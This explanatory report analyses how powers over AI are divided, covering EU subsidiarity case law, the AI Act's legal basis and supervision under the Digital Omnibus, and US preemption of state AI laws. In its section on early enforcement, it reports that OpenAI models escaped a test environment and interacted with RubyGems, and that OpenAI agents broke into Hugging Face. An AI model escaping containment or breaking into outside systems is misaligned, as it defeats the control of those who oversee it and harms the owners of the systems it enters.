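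The duty to help suggests a compromise in which the system advises the council and the council decides. Rost discusses a precedent from 2016, when Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending but could not let it determine the sentence. This arrangement works as long as judges can form their own view. A council that could not follow the system's reasoning, and that did worse whenever it disagreed, would soon approve whatever the system recommended, and its residents would govern themselves in name only.

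People can also vote their self-government away. Rost describes legislatures that hand the system one field after another, each time by a fully democratic decision, because it did well in the last. If the system exceeded its mandate in a crisis and succeeded, legislators would probably approve its action afterwards. It could also justify expansion by pointing to real connections between its field and others. Rost treats this as a problem that good design might solve, and suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle boundaries.

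These remedies seem to have weaknesses. A rigid constitution would reduce self-government by stopping voters from making a choice they might have good reasons to make. The independent body would have to judge whether an expansion was justified, and it might be unable to check the evidence without the system's help.

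## Why subsidiarity is weakly enforced in European Union law

The Maastricht Treaty, which took effect in 1993, made subsidiarity a general rule of European Union law. Since 2009, the Lisbon Treaty has given national parliaments a formal way to object to proposals they think breach it. The rule has blocked very little legislation. Parliaments have forced the Commission to reconsider three proposals, and by June 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had never annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity.

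### What Article 5(3) requires

Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, quoted in the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), sets two subsidiarity tests, and an EU law must pass both. First, the EU may act only if the objectives of its action "cannot be sufficiently achieved by the Member States", including their regional and local governments. Second, the EU must be able to achieve those objectives better because of the action's scale or effects.

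A law can pass the second test and still fail the first, so on paper the treaty follows the stricter version of the principle, which protects any lower level of government that can do the job adequately.

Neither test applies where the EU has exclusive competence, because member states have already given up the power to legislate there.

Article 5 contains two other rules that are easy to confuse with subsidiarity: conferral and proportionality. The EU's ban on employers using AI to read their workers' emotions must satisfy all three. Conferral requires a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that gives the EU the power to make such a law. Subsidiarity requires the EU not to act if member states could protect workers well enough themselves. Proportionality requires the ban to go no further than its aim requires, so it would be unlawful if a duty to inform workers would protect them just as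 well.

### Eight weeks and 54 votes

Protocol 2 to the treaties lets national parliaments check proposals before they become law. It works as follows:

1. The Commission sends its proposal to every national parliament.
2. Unless the field is one of exclusive competence, each parliament, or either chamber of a parliament that has two, then has eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why the proposal breaches subsidiarity.
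3. Every parliament has two votes, which two chambers split between them. With 27 member states, that makes 54 votes.
4. If reasoned opinions account for a third of the votes (18), the Commission must review the proposal. This is a "yellow card". For proposals on police and criminal justice, a quarter (14) is enough. The Commission may keep, change or withdraw the proposal, but has to give reasons.
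5. If they account for a majority (28) and the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers are to decide on the law jointly, the result is an "orange card". Should the Commission keep the proposal, 55% of the Council's members or a majority of votes in the European Parliament can end it.

Even an orange card leaves the final decision to EU institutions, and parliaments have never managed to issue one.

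The first yellow card came in 2012, against a proposal on the right to strike in disputes affecting companies that operate across borders. Twelve national parliamentary chambers with 19 votes objected. The Commission denied any breach of subsidiarity and said it was withdrawing the proposal because the text lacked support in the Council and the European Parliament. The proposal would probably have failed anyway, so its withdrawal is doubtful evidence that the card worked.

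In 2013, national parliaments objected to a proposal for a European public prosecutor, who would bring cases over fraud against the EU budget. Within weeks, the Commission decided to keep the proposal. The law needed unanimous support in the Council, and the governments could not agree, so in 2017 a group of 20 member states created the office among themselves. The unanimity rule did far more than the parliaments' objections to let the other states stay out.

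The third card, in 2016, concerned a Commission proposal that workers posted temporarily to another member state by their employers should receive the same pay as local workers. Parliaments in 11 member states objected, ten of them in central and eastern Europe, where many of the posting companies were based. The Commission replied that posting is cross-border by definition and kept the proposal, which became law in 2018. The objectors were probably worried mainly about losing a wage advantage, but the protocol let them object only on grounds of subsidiarity.

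The European Parliament counts 577 reasoned opinions since 2009. The yearly counts in the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) total 528 from 2010 to 2024, with a peak of 84 in 2013. In 2024 national parliaments sent the Commission 252 opinions, but only 14 were reasoned opinions. Sweden's parliament sent six of the 14.

The Commission points out that parliaments had fewer proposals to object to in 2024 because it was a year of transition between two Commissions. But the number of reasoned opinions hardly recovered in 2025, when IPEX, the platform on which parliaments share their scrutiny of EU proposals, recorded 18. No proposal that year drew more than two.

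A single parliament has little reason to write a reasoned opinion. The opinion triggers no review unless many other parliaments object within the same eight weeks, and the Commission replies to ordinary comments too, through what it calls the political dialogue. National parliaments sent 377 such comments in 2025. The European Parliament also cites the short deadline and the difficulty of following EU law-making. It wants 12 weeks, and a conference of national parliaments' EU committees has asked for ten weeks and a lower threshold of one quarter of the votes. More time might help, but the lower threshold would have changed nothing in 2024 or 2025, when no proposal drew more than six votes.

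Parliaments also use the procedure loosely. Those six votes were against a proposal for a common way to calculate large companies' taxable income. All three reasoned opinions argued that the EU has no competence in direct taxation, which is an objection about conferral rather than subsidiarity.

### How the Court of Justice applies the test

Once the EU has adopted a law, a member state can ask the Court of Justice to annul it for breaching subsidiarity, and a national parliament can have its government bring the case. Companies can raise the issue in national courts, which may refer it to the Court of Justice.

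In the Working Time case of 1996, the United Kingdom challenged a directive that limited weekly working hours. It argued, among other things, that the Council had not shown why the EU had to act. The Court answered in a few lines that once the Council had found it necessary to improve workers' health and safety and to harmonise conditions across member states, that objective "necessarily presupposes Community-wide action". The Court did strike out one sentence, which favoured Sunday as the weekly day of rest, because the Council had not explained why Sunday was better for workers' health than any other day.

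*Vodafone* (2010) concerned a cap on what mobile phone companies charge customers for using their phones abroad. Operators accepted that the EU could limit the wholesale prices that networks charge each other, but argued that national regulators could regulate retail prices. The Court held that the two prices depend on each other, so the EU could regulate both.

In *Estonia v Parliament and Council* (2015), Estonia complained that an accounting directive limited what governments could demand from small companies, and that the EU had ignored the country's particular situation. The Court held that subsidiarity does not limit the EU's competence because of any one member state's situation. The European Parliament objects to a similar holding on proportionality in the same judgment, and insists that national circumstances are relevant when the EU drafts laws.

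In *Philip Morris* (2016), the Court upheld a directive's ban on menthol cigarettes. The directive had two objectives, a smoothly working market in tobacco products and better health. The Court was willing to suppose that member states might achieve the health objective better on their own. But some would then ban menthol and others would not, which would frustrate the market objective. The Court upheld the ban because the two objectives depended on each other.

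The latest challenge, brought by the French National Assembly in 2024, is the first from a chamber of a national parliament. It asks the Court to annul a regulation that determines which member state handles an asylum claim. In June 2026 an Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the judges, recommended that they reject the action, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026). Courthouse News' *French bid to sink EU migration pact hits troubled waters* reports that the Advocate General thought the EU had good reason to act together.

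### Three explanations for the Court's record

Judges may lack the evidence to enforce subsidiarity strictly. To apply its two tests properly, they would have to predict what 27 governments would do without an EU law, then compare that with what the EU would achieve, and even economists struggle with such comparisons. The Court therefore gives the legislature broad discretion over political, economic and social choices, and seldom intervenes unless a mistake is obvious.

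This is a good reason for judges not to make the comparison themselves, but they could still require the legislature to make it. The Court did something similar in October 2024, as the European Commission describes. EU law had required lorries in international transport to return to a base in their company's home state every eight weeks. The European Parliament and the Council had added the rule during negotiations and could not produce the basic data they had relied on. The Court annulled the rule for that reason, without deciding whether it was proportionate. Judges could ask for similar data on what member states cannot do. Germany's Constitutional Court also found a way to enforce a comparable limit on federal laws.

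A second explanation is that the Court favours European integration. It is a central institution, and a judgment against the EU on subsidiarity would invite many more challenges. A European Parliament resolution notes the Court's "perceived reluctance" to enforce the principle and warns that this may discourage member states from bringing cases. The resolution isn't a neutral source, since it passed by 337 votes to 245 with a majority of Christian Democrat, Conservative and far-right groups, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants national parliaments to be involved*. A general preference for integration also fits poorly with the lorry judgment and with the Tobacco Advertising judgment of 2000, in which the Court annulled a whole directive because the EU had no power to adopt it. If the Court is biased, its bias must affect subsidiarity much more than other grounds of challenge.

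The third explanation is that the test is circular, which is close to Gareth Davies's objection that subsidiarity takes the common goals as given. Article 5(3) compares how well the EU and its member states can achieve "the objectives of the proposed action", but the EU chooses those objectives. A law whose objective is common rules therefore passes both parts of the test by definition. The Working Time judgment is an almost pure example, because the Council's stated objective included harmonisation and the Court reasoned that harmonisation requires EU action.

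The subsidiarity test can become harder for the EU to pass when each objective is redefined as a result for people. In Working Time, the objective would be fewer tired and injured workers. Britain could have limited working hours by itself, so the EU would have needed another argument, perhaps that countries were keeping hours long to attract employers. That may be right, but it needs evidence. In *Philip Morris*, the objective would be fewer smokers, which the Court itself thought member states might achieve better alone.

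*Vodafone* is different because a French regulator could not control what a Spanish network charged a French company for its customers' calls in Spain. Member states acting separately would have found it hard to make calls cheaper for travellers, even if that were the only objective. The subsidiarity test therefore has some content when there is a real spillover, but not when uniformity is the only thing member states can't provide.

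Uniform rules save companies the cost of following 27 different sets, and a defender of the Court could fairly say that the treaties made a common market one of the EU's purposes, so judges can't treat it as an illegitimate objective. But under the Court's approach, the EU rarely has to show how large that cost is. Circularity seems the best of the three explanations, because it accounts for the Court's willingness to annul laws on other grounds. The broad discretion makes the problem worse, since judges who don't question the stated objective have little left to review.

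### The minimum wage judgment

Opponents of the EU's 2022 directive on minimum wages challenged it first on subsidiarity and then on the limits of the EU's powers. The parliaments of Denmark and Sweden, where unions and employers negotiate wages without a statutory minimum, sent reasoned opinions against the proposal, but far too few parliaments did so to trigger a yellow card. Both countries were then outvoted in the Council. Denmark challenged the directive before the Court, arguing that it regulated "pay" and the right of association, which Article 153(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union excludes from the EU's powers over social policy.

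This time the objection partly succeeded. In November 2025 the Court annulled two provisions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025). One listed criteria, such as purchasing power and productivity, that governments had to consider when setting a statutory minimum wage. The other stopped governments that index the minimum wage automatically from letting the index reduce it. The Court found that both interfered directly with the determination of pay. It upheld the rest of the directive, which it found only had effects on pay.

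An explicit exclusion is easier to enforce than subsidiarity because it covers a specific subject, such as pay. Judges can check a law against the treaty's wording to see whether it sets pay. They don't have to predict what governments would do without the law, and the EU can't avoid the exclusion by saying that its objective is common rules.

The judgment still offers only modest support for strict enforcement. The Advocate General had proposed annulling the whole directive, but the Court annulled only two provisions. Inês Quadros, in Verfassungsblog's *Case C‑19/23 on the Minimum Wage Directive* (2026), finds it hard to guess which measures would interfere directly with pay if a directive on adequate wages mostly does not. The Court had already addressed this kind of criticism in its judgment, arguing that a wider exclusion would leave the EU little real power over working conditions. Denmark's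 victory was also odd, because both annulled provisions applied only to countries with a statutory minimum wage, which Denmark does not have.

The Court of Justice enforces explicit limits on EU powers more readily than subsidiarity, though it interprets those limits narrowly. A member state that wants to keep a power over AI would therefore do better to have the treaty exclude that power by name than to rely on Article 5(3).

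### Political checks and the AI Act

Courts may not need to enforce subsidiarity because the political process already does. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity* makes a version of this argument. Unless the matter is urgent, every proposal likely to have significant effects comes with an impact assessment that must analyse subsidiarity. The Commission answers each opinion from a national parliament, and gives a joint reply when objections reach seven votes. It also thinks the European Parliament and the Council can often act on an objection more directly than the Commission can by changing its proposal. National ministers, who sit in the Council, have reason to protect their own powers.

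The absence of annulments doesn't show whether the EU seldom breaches the principle or the Court never enforces it, since either would produce the same record. Cases in which a minority of member states objects are more informative. Where the Council must be unanimous, as for the European prosecutor, ministers can protect their countries without a court. But most EU laws need only the votes of 55% of member states with 65% of the population. Opponents of the rules on posted workers and minimum wages used every political check available to them and lost. Ministers may also like EU rules that spare them a fight with their own parliaments.

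National parliaments made little use of these checks against the EU's AI rules. None appears to have sent a reasoned opinion against the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, though several chambers, including Germany's Bundesrat, sent comments. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act in a package known as the digital omnibus. At most one chamber had sent a reasoned opinion against the omnibus by the end of that year, since it is not among the four proposals that IPEX lists as having drawn two in 2025. The eight-week period for sending opinions continued into 2026.

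National parliaments may have agreed that AI systems sold across the single market need EU rules, a sensible view for much of the Act, but their silence is weak evidence of this because reasoned opinions are so rare on any subject. It is no evidence of their view on the rules for general-purpose models, which were missing from the 2021 proposal. The Council and the European Parliament added those rules during negotiations, after the eight weeks had ended, and the protocol gave national parliaments no second period in which to object. The lorry rule had entered EU law in the same way. The European Commission holds that assessing subsidiarity at that stage is a matter for the European Parliament and the Council, the two institutions that make the additions.

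## How the EU AI Act divides powers between the Union and its member states

The EU had to base its AI Act on treaty articles written for other purposes, and it used two. Nearly all of the Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. Article 16, which lets the EU make rules on personal data, supports only certain restrictions on police use of AI to identify people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features, sort people into groups by such features, or predict who will commit a crime.

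A rule's legal basis affects who must follow it. Denmark has opted out of most EU law on policing, and Ireland can decide case by case whether to take part. The restrictions based on Article 16 therefore don't bind Danish police, and they bind Irish police only where Ireland has joined the related EU rules on police cooperation.

### The argument from the internal market

The Court of Justice set the main test for Article 114 in the Tobacco Advertising judgment of 2000. Germany had challenged a directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising. The Court accepted that the EU could restrict advertisements in magazines, which cross borders. But it found that banning advertisements on hotel ashtrays and parasols did not help trade between member states, and it annulled the whole directive.

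Applied to the AI Act, the argument runs as follows:

1. The EU may harmonise national rules under Article 114 if its law genuinely aims to improve the internal market. Differences between national rules, and an abstract risk that they will obstruct trade, are not enough.
2. The EU may act before any obstacle exists, as long as obstacles are likely and the law is designed to prevent them.
3. Companies sell AI systems across borders, and without an EU law, member states would probably have made differing rules for them.
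4. Differing rules would have forced companies to redesign or retest the same system for each country.
5. The Act sets one list of requirements, and a system that meets them can be sold in every member state.

Therefore Article 114 gives the EU the power to make the Act.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because there were few national AI laws to harmonise when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Act's preamble says only that "certain Member States have already explored the adoption of national rules". In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Marušić concludes from this wording that the Act could not also rely on Article 114 to remove distortions of competition caused by differing national laws.

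The EU's defenders can reply that the Court requires only that obstacles be likely. Marušić adds that a 2015 judgment, in a case brought by Inuit groups, made this requirement easier to meet, because the preamble need only describe the general situation and not say which member states' rules are the problem. Waiting would also have meant that companies had to adapt first to 27 national laws and then to an EU law.

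Later events partly support the prediction. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and Italians lost access to it for about a month while people in other member states kept theirs. But the authority was applying EU data protection law, so the episode also shows that common rules don't guarantee common enforcement. Spain provides a weaker example. Three weeks after the Commission's proposal, it required employers to tell workers' representatives how algorithms affect working conditions, but the AI Act lets Spain keep that rule, so it is poor evidence of an obstacle that the Act removes.

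The EU probably meets the Court's test, partly because the test is easy to meet. Almost any new technology could plausibly attract differing national laws.

### A market law that protects rights

The other main objection is that the Act's real purpose is to protect fundamental rights. Its ban on using AI to read pupils' emotions, for example, is hard to explain as a measure to help trade. Critics accuse the EU of "competence creep", which means using its broad power over the market to legislate on matters such as education and policing, where its powers are narrower. Marušić warns that if protecting rights is the Act's core aim rather than a side effect, the EU may have chosen the wrong legal basis.

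The Tobacco Advertising judgment itself provides a good reply, because the Court said that once a law meets the conditions for market harmonisation, the EU may rely on that power even if public health was a decisive factor in its choices. Article 114, which grants that power, also requires the Commission to aim for a high level of health, safety and consumer protection in its proposals. Any common rule for hiring software has to set how much discrimination testing is enough, so the EU can't create the market without also deciding how far to protect applicants. Marušić similarly argues that the Act builds a "common regulated market" in which trade and public interests belong together, but also thinks that by using Article 16 as a second legal basis, the EU admitted that Article 114 could not support the whole Act.

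This reply is weaker for systems that nobody sells. If a city's welfare office writes its own software to decide who gets benefits, the Act covers the software once the office starts using it, even though it never crosses a border or competes with a company's product. In that respect, it seems similar to the hotel ashtrays. A defender could answer that exempting in-house software would encourage public bodies to build systems instead of buying them, to avoid the rules, and that this would hurt outside suppliers. That is plausible for large agencies with their own programmers, but less so for a small town. The EU could have avoided the difficulty by limiting the Act to systems on the market, but residents would then have had less protection from in-house systems than from purchased ones.

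### What member states can still decide

For most purposes, member states can neither weaken the Act's requirements nor add stricter ones. According to its first recital, one of the numbered explanations before the articles, they may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. France can't, for instance, require exam-marking software to pass a stricter accuracy test than the EU's before a company sells it there. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state ask the Commission to approve a stricter rule. If the rule is new, the state must provide new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and the problem must be specific to that country.

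Worker protection is an exception, where the Act sets only minimum standards. Under Article 2(11), member states may keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and may allow unions to negotiate better terms. For example, the Act does not affect Germany's rule that an employer generally needs the agreement of the employees' elected works council to introduce software capable of monitoring staff.

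The scope of Article 2(11) is less clear. A member state that banned employers from ranking applicants with AI would be regulating employers, as the article allows, but it would also make hiring software almost impossible to sell there, even if the software met every EU requirement. Applicants also may not count as workers before they have a job. A court would have to choose between the purpose of the exception and the purpose of the Act.

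Member states have a different kind of choice about live face recognition. The Act forbids police to use it in public spaces unless national law permits it, and national law may permit it only for three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a foreseeable terrorist attack
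- to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes

A judge or independent authority must normally give approval each time before police use real-time biometric identification in public places. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. A member state can permit all, some or none of the three purposes the Act allows. National parliaments therefore decide whether their police get this power, but can't extend it beyond the EU's limits. This division seems sensible because countries differ on the question and a bad decision mainly harms people in the country that makes it.

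### The national security exemption

The EU treaties limit the Union's role in national security, just as they exclude pay from EU social policy, an exclusion the Court enforced in part in the minimum wage case. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act accordingly exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity carries out the activity, so a private contractor that runs a system for an intelligence service is exempt too.

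In October 2020 the Court had taken a narrower view of what Article 4(2) protects. The Privacy International case concerned British powers to make telecoms companies pass bulk data about their customers' communications to the intelligence agencies. La Quadrature du Net concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data. The governments argued that these were matters of national security and so outside EU law. The Court held that EU privacy law applies when a state imposes duties on companies, though not to what the state does entirely by itself. It ruled out the bulk transfers in the British case. In La Quadrature du Net, it allowed a government to order bulk storage only while the country faced a real and serious threat to national security, either present or foreseeable, and only for a limited time with independent review.

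Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Act's national security exemption ignores the Court of Justice's distinction between purely governmental activity and activity that involves companies. Vogiatzoglou concludes that the exemption arguably conflicts with the Court's case law, which prevails over the Act. Member states had tried to get nearly the same wording into a proposed privacy regulation in 2021.

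One difficulty with this argument is that the 2020 rulings established only that the EU may regulate companies that work for intelligence services, not that it must. The EU often leaves part of a field unregulated, and it could have written no AI Act at all, so the exemption may be a decision to use less than its full power. Vogiatzoglou's argument about data protection is stronger. An intelligence service that gets personal data from an internet provider or the police can't rely on the AI Act to escape EU privacy law, because that law has its own scope, which the Court has already interpreted.

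Suppose a supplier installs face recognition cameras in a railway station for both the police and an intelligence service. The system is not exclusively for national security, so the supplier must meet the Act's requirements. The police may use it live only for the three permitted purposes and with approval. The intelligence service can use it for national security without meeting any of the Act's conditions. A supplier could sell a compliant version to both customers, so it seems unlikely that suppliers will have to develop a second, non-compliant version, as Vogiatzoglou expects. The national security exemption probably matters more for how governments use the cameras than for how companies build them.

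Police and national security uses can be hard to separate. The Act allows police to use live face recognition against threats such as a planned bombing, and the Court gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. If police and intelligence officers work together on the case, the government can avoid needing approval under the Act by saying that the intelligence service is running the search. The Court distinguishes national security from ordinary public security by how serious and specific the threat is, but Vogiatzoglou points out that nobody can apply such a test in advance, when a supplier puts the system on the market.

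Hungary is an easier case. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let police ban the Budapest Pride march and use face recognition to identify people who went anyway. Those people risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The government said it was protecting children. Even if it had cited national security, a peaceful march falls far outside the Court's definition, which covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. Attending a banned march also falls outside the three purposes for which police may use live face recognition.

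The outcome would therefore depend on what counts as live identification. The Act includes identification after a short delay, so that police can't evade the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it doesn't specify how long that delay can be. If Hungarian police had matched their recordings against official photographs a week later, the ban would probably not have applied. The Act has a separate rule against untargeted searches of recordings with no link to a crime, but it is one of the rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027. More than 100,000 people joined the march in June 2025, and the police later said they would take no action against them.

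National enforcement is also at its weakest here, because a Hungarian authority would normally have to enforce the Act against Hungarian police for doing what Hungary's parliament had authorised. The Commission can bring a member state before the Court, but this often takes years.

### Who supervises which system

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other AI. The AI Office's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order a developer to reduce risks. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

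The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the Parliament passed in June and which took effect in July, moved the boundary between Union and national powers. It made the AI Office the only supervisor for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another company in the same corporate group. The original Act had already given the AI Office a role where a single company made both the model and the system. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

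The Omnibus then returns several kinds of system from the first group to national authorities, mainly because specialised national supervisors already exist. The table gives examples.

| AI system | Supervisor of the provider |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that a developer builds on its own model | AI Office |
| Hiring software from a subsidiary of the model's developer | AI Office |
| The same hiring software from an independent company | National authority |
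| Assistant built into a very large social network | AI Office |
| Medical device that uses its maker's own model | National authority |
| Safety software for a power grid, built on its maker's own model | National authority |
| Credit scoring that a bank builds on its own model | National authority |
| Software that helps judges research the law | National authority |

If a frontier developer buys a company that makes hiring software, the software can therefore come under a different supervisor even if nothing about it has changed. This arrangement lets one supervisor examine both the software and the underlying model, which may be the source of a fault. But a model's faults can affect an independent company's software just as badly, and in that case the national authority has to ask the European Commission for help with the model.

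National authorities still supervise employers and other deployers, unless the deployer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. If a shop in Lyon uses a frontier developer's hiring software, the AI Office supervises the developer and a French authority supervises the shop. This split is close to the one that follows from applying the economic criteria to hiring software.

National authorities also have a role in the AI Office's own cases. They can ask it to investigate a company, and it must reply within four months. It must warn them before taking a system off their market. When its officials inspect a company's offices, national police may have to help them get in. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive, but can't question whether the investigation is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review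 the legality of the AI Office's decision.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real". That may be fair for the burdens on companies, which the EU mostly postponed, but the transfer of supervision is real. A few changes moved power away from the Union. The Commission can no longer impose a single template for how companies monitor high-risk systems after sale, and may only issue guidance. Member states can also now let companies test AI in cars, aircraft and machinery under real conditions, within frameworks that each country designs.

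The recitals to the Omnibus justify central supervision by the need for coherence and the wide reach of these systems, and also mention delays at national level. Member states had to name a single contact point for supervision by August 2025. By March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The delays show that many governments were slow, but not that they were unable to do the work.

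### Staffing and early enforcement

The AI Office has a small staff for its responsibilities. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the office's new powers began. The EU was adding 38 people to the office to monitor companies, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

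These numbers are a reason to hire more people, but a poor argument for returning the work to member states, because each of the 27 would then need the same scarce experts. A shortage at the centre does more harm under exclusive competence, though, because a national authority can't take over a case if the AI Office acts too slowly.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A single member state would have struggled to question so many foreign companies at once and get answers.

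The EU has had more trouble learning about incidents. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The Commission later admitted that OpenAI had not submitted the report the Act requires, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The duty to report already applied in May, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. By October, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about break-ins by their models. It had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' reporting.

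Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and the disagreement stems from the Act's basis in Article 114. As a market law, the Act regulates companies that place models on the EU market, and Article 2(8) exempts testing and development before that point. The Commission told Soares that the duties on the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle", from the start of the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus about models still in testing, because the Act is built on concepts from product law. The Commission has the better case when a company tests a new version of a model it already sells in Europe, but its case is weaker for an entirely new model that the company may never release.

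If the Act does not cover such a model, the member states keep the power to regulate it under the principle of conferral. Most of them could do little with that power. France could inspect tests at Mistral, which is based in Paris, but OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their training and testing in the United States.

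## Federal preemption and state AI laws in the United States

The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their training, has no general federal law on AI, so states are largely free to regulate developers. Since 2025, the Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress have tried to stop states from doing so, mostly with measures that have little legal force.

### How federal law displaces state law

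Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Preemption is "express" when Congress bars states by statute from making certain rules. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars state rules on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that this clause left much to the states, which continued to license pilots, zone the land around airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage.

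Courts can infer field preemption without an express preemption clause when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves states no room. They have held that the Atomic Energy Act preempts state regulation of the construction and operation of nuclear plants, as well as state laws that aim to protect people from radiation. But in 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep a moratorium on new reactors because the state had an economic reason for it.

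Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. If a federal statute required developers to keep certain safety tests secret and a state required them to publish the same tests, the state law would be preempted. Obstruction is harder to prove because a judge first has to decide what Congress was trying to do.

A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Federal medical device law is largely a ceiling because states may not set requirements "different from" the federal ones.

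Because no federal statute governs how companies develop AI models, opponents of state AI laws have little basis for arguing field or conflict preemption.

### Two constitutional limits

Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress can't give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow. Congress could have banned the betting itself, but it could not require states to keep their own bans.

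A valid preemption clause must therefore regulate private people or companies, or give them rights. Fu and Phillips-Robins take *Murphy* to mean that Congress can't bar state laws in a field unless a federal scheme regulates the private actors in it. The Court read the Airline Deregulation Act more permissively. The Act's preemption clause is worded as an order to the states, but the Court said that it gives airlines a right to do business free of certain state rules. Congress could probably give AI companies a similar right, even with few federal duties attached.

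The other limit, on the states, comes from Congress's constitutional power over commerce between states. Courts infer from this power that states may not interfere with such commerce too much, even when Congress has done nothing. This rule, known as the "dormant" commerce clause, mainly stops states from favouring their own businesses.

In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), farmers used the dormant Commerce Clause to challenge a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns were in other states. All the justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. They disagreed about an older test, which asks whether the burden on commerce clearly exceeds the local benefits, and California won five to four.

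Like the farmers in *Ross*, a developer who challenged California's frontier law on this ground would have to prove an excessive burden, because the law treats Californian companies like any others. The economic objection that one state's voters impose costs on everyone else may be a good reason for Congress to act, but it is unlikely to persuade a court after that decision.

### From the moratorium to "floor preemption"

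In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing almost any state or local law that regulated AI specifically. If enacted, it would have bound the states unless a court found that it broke the rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* that Congress cannot issue direct orders to state legislatures. Senators cut it to five years and applied it only to states that accepted new federal money for broadband, so a state could have kept its AI laws by refusing the money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to drop it. In November Republicans tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed.

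President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money. An executive order directs federal officials but can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to sue on legal grounds that a judge will accept. The funding restriction is also open to challenge, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to set conditions on federal spending.

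In March 2026 the White House published a framework recommending that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework had no legal effect.

Two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years but spared laws on how people use them. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would "federalize". In return, the draft would have created a system in which independent companies regularly check whether developers' protections are adequate, according to LawAI, the institute where Bullock works. Congress could have enacted all of this, but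 a discussion draft has no legal force.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposal describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The executive order had asked for a statement on state laws that make developers alter truthful output, on the theory that such laws require deception, but a company can test hiring software for discrimination without deceiving anyone.

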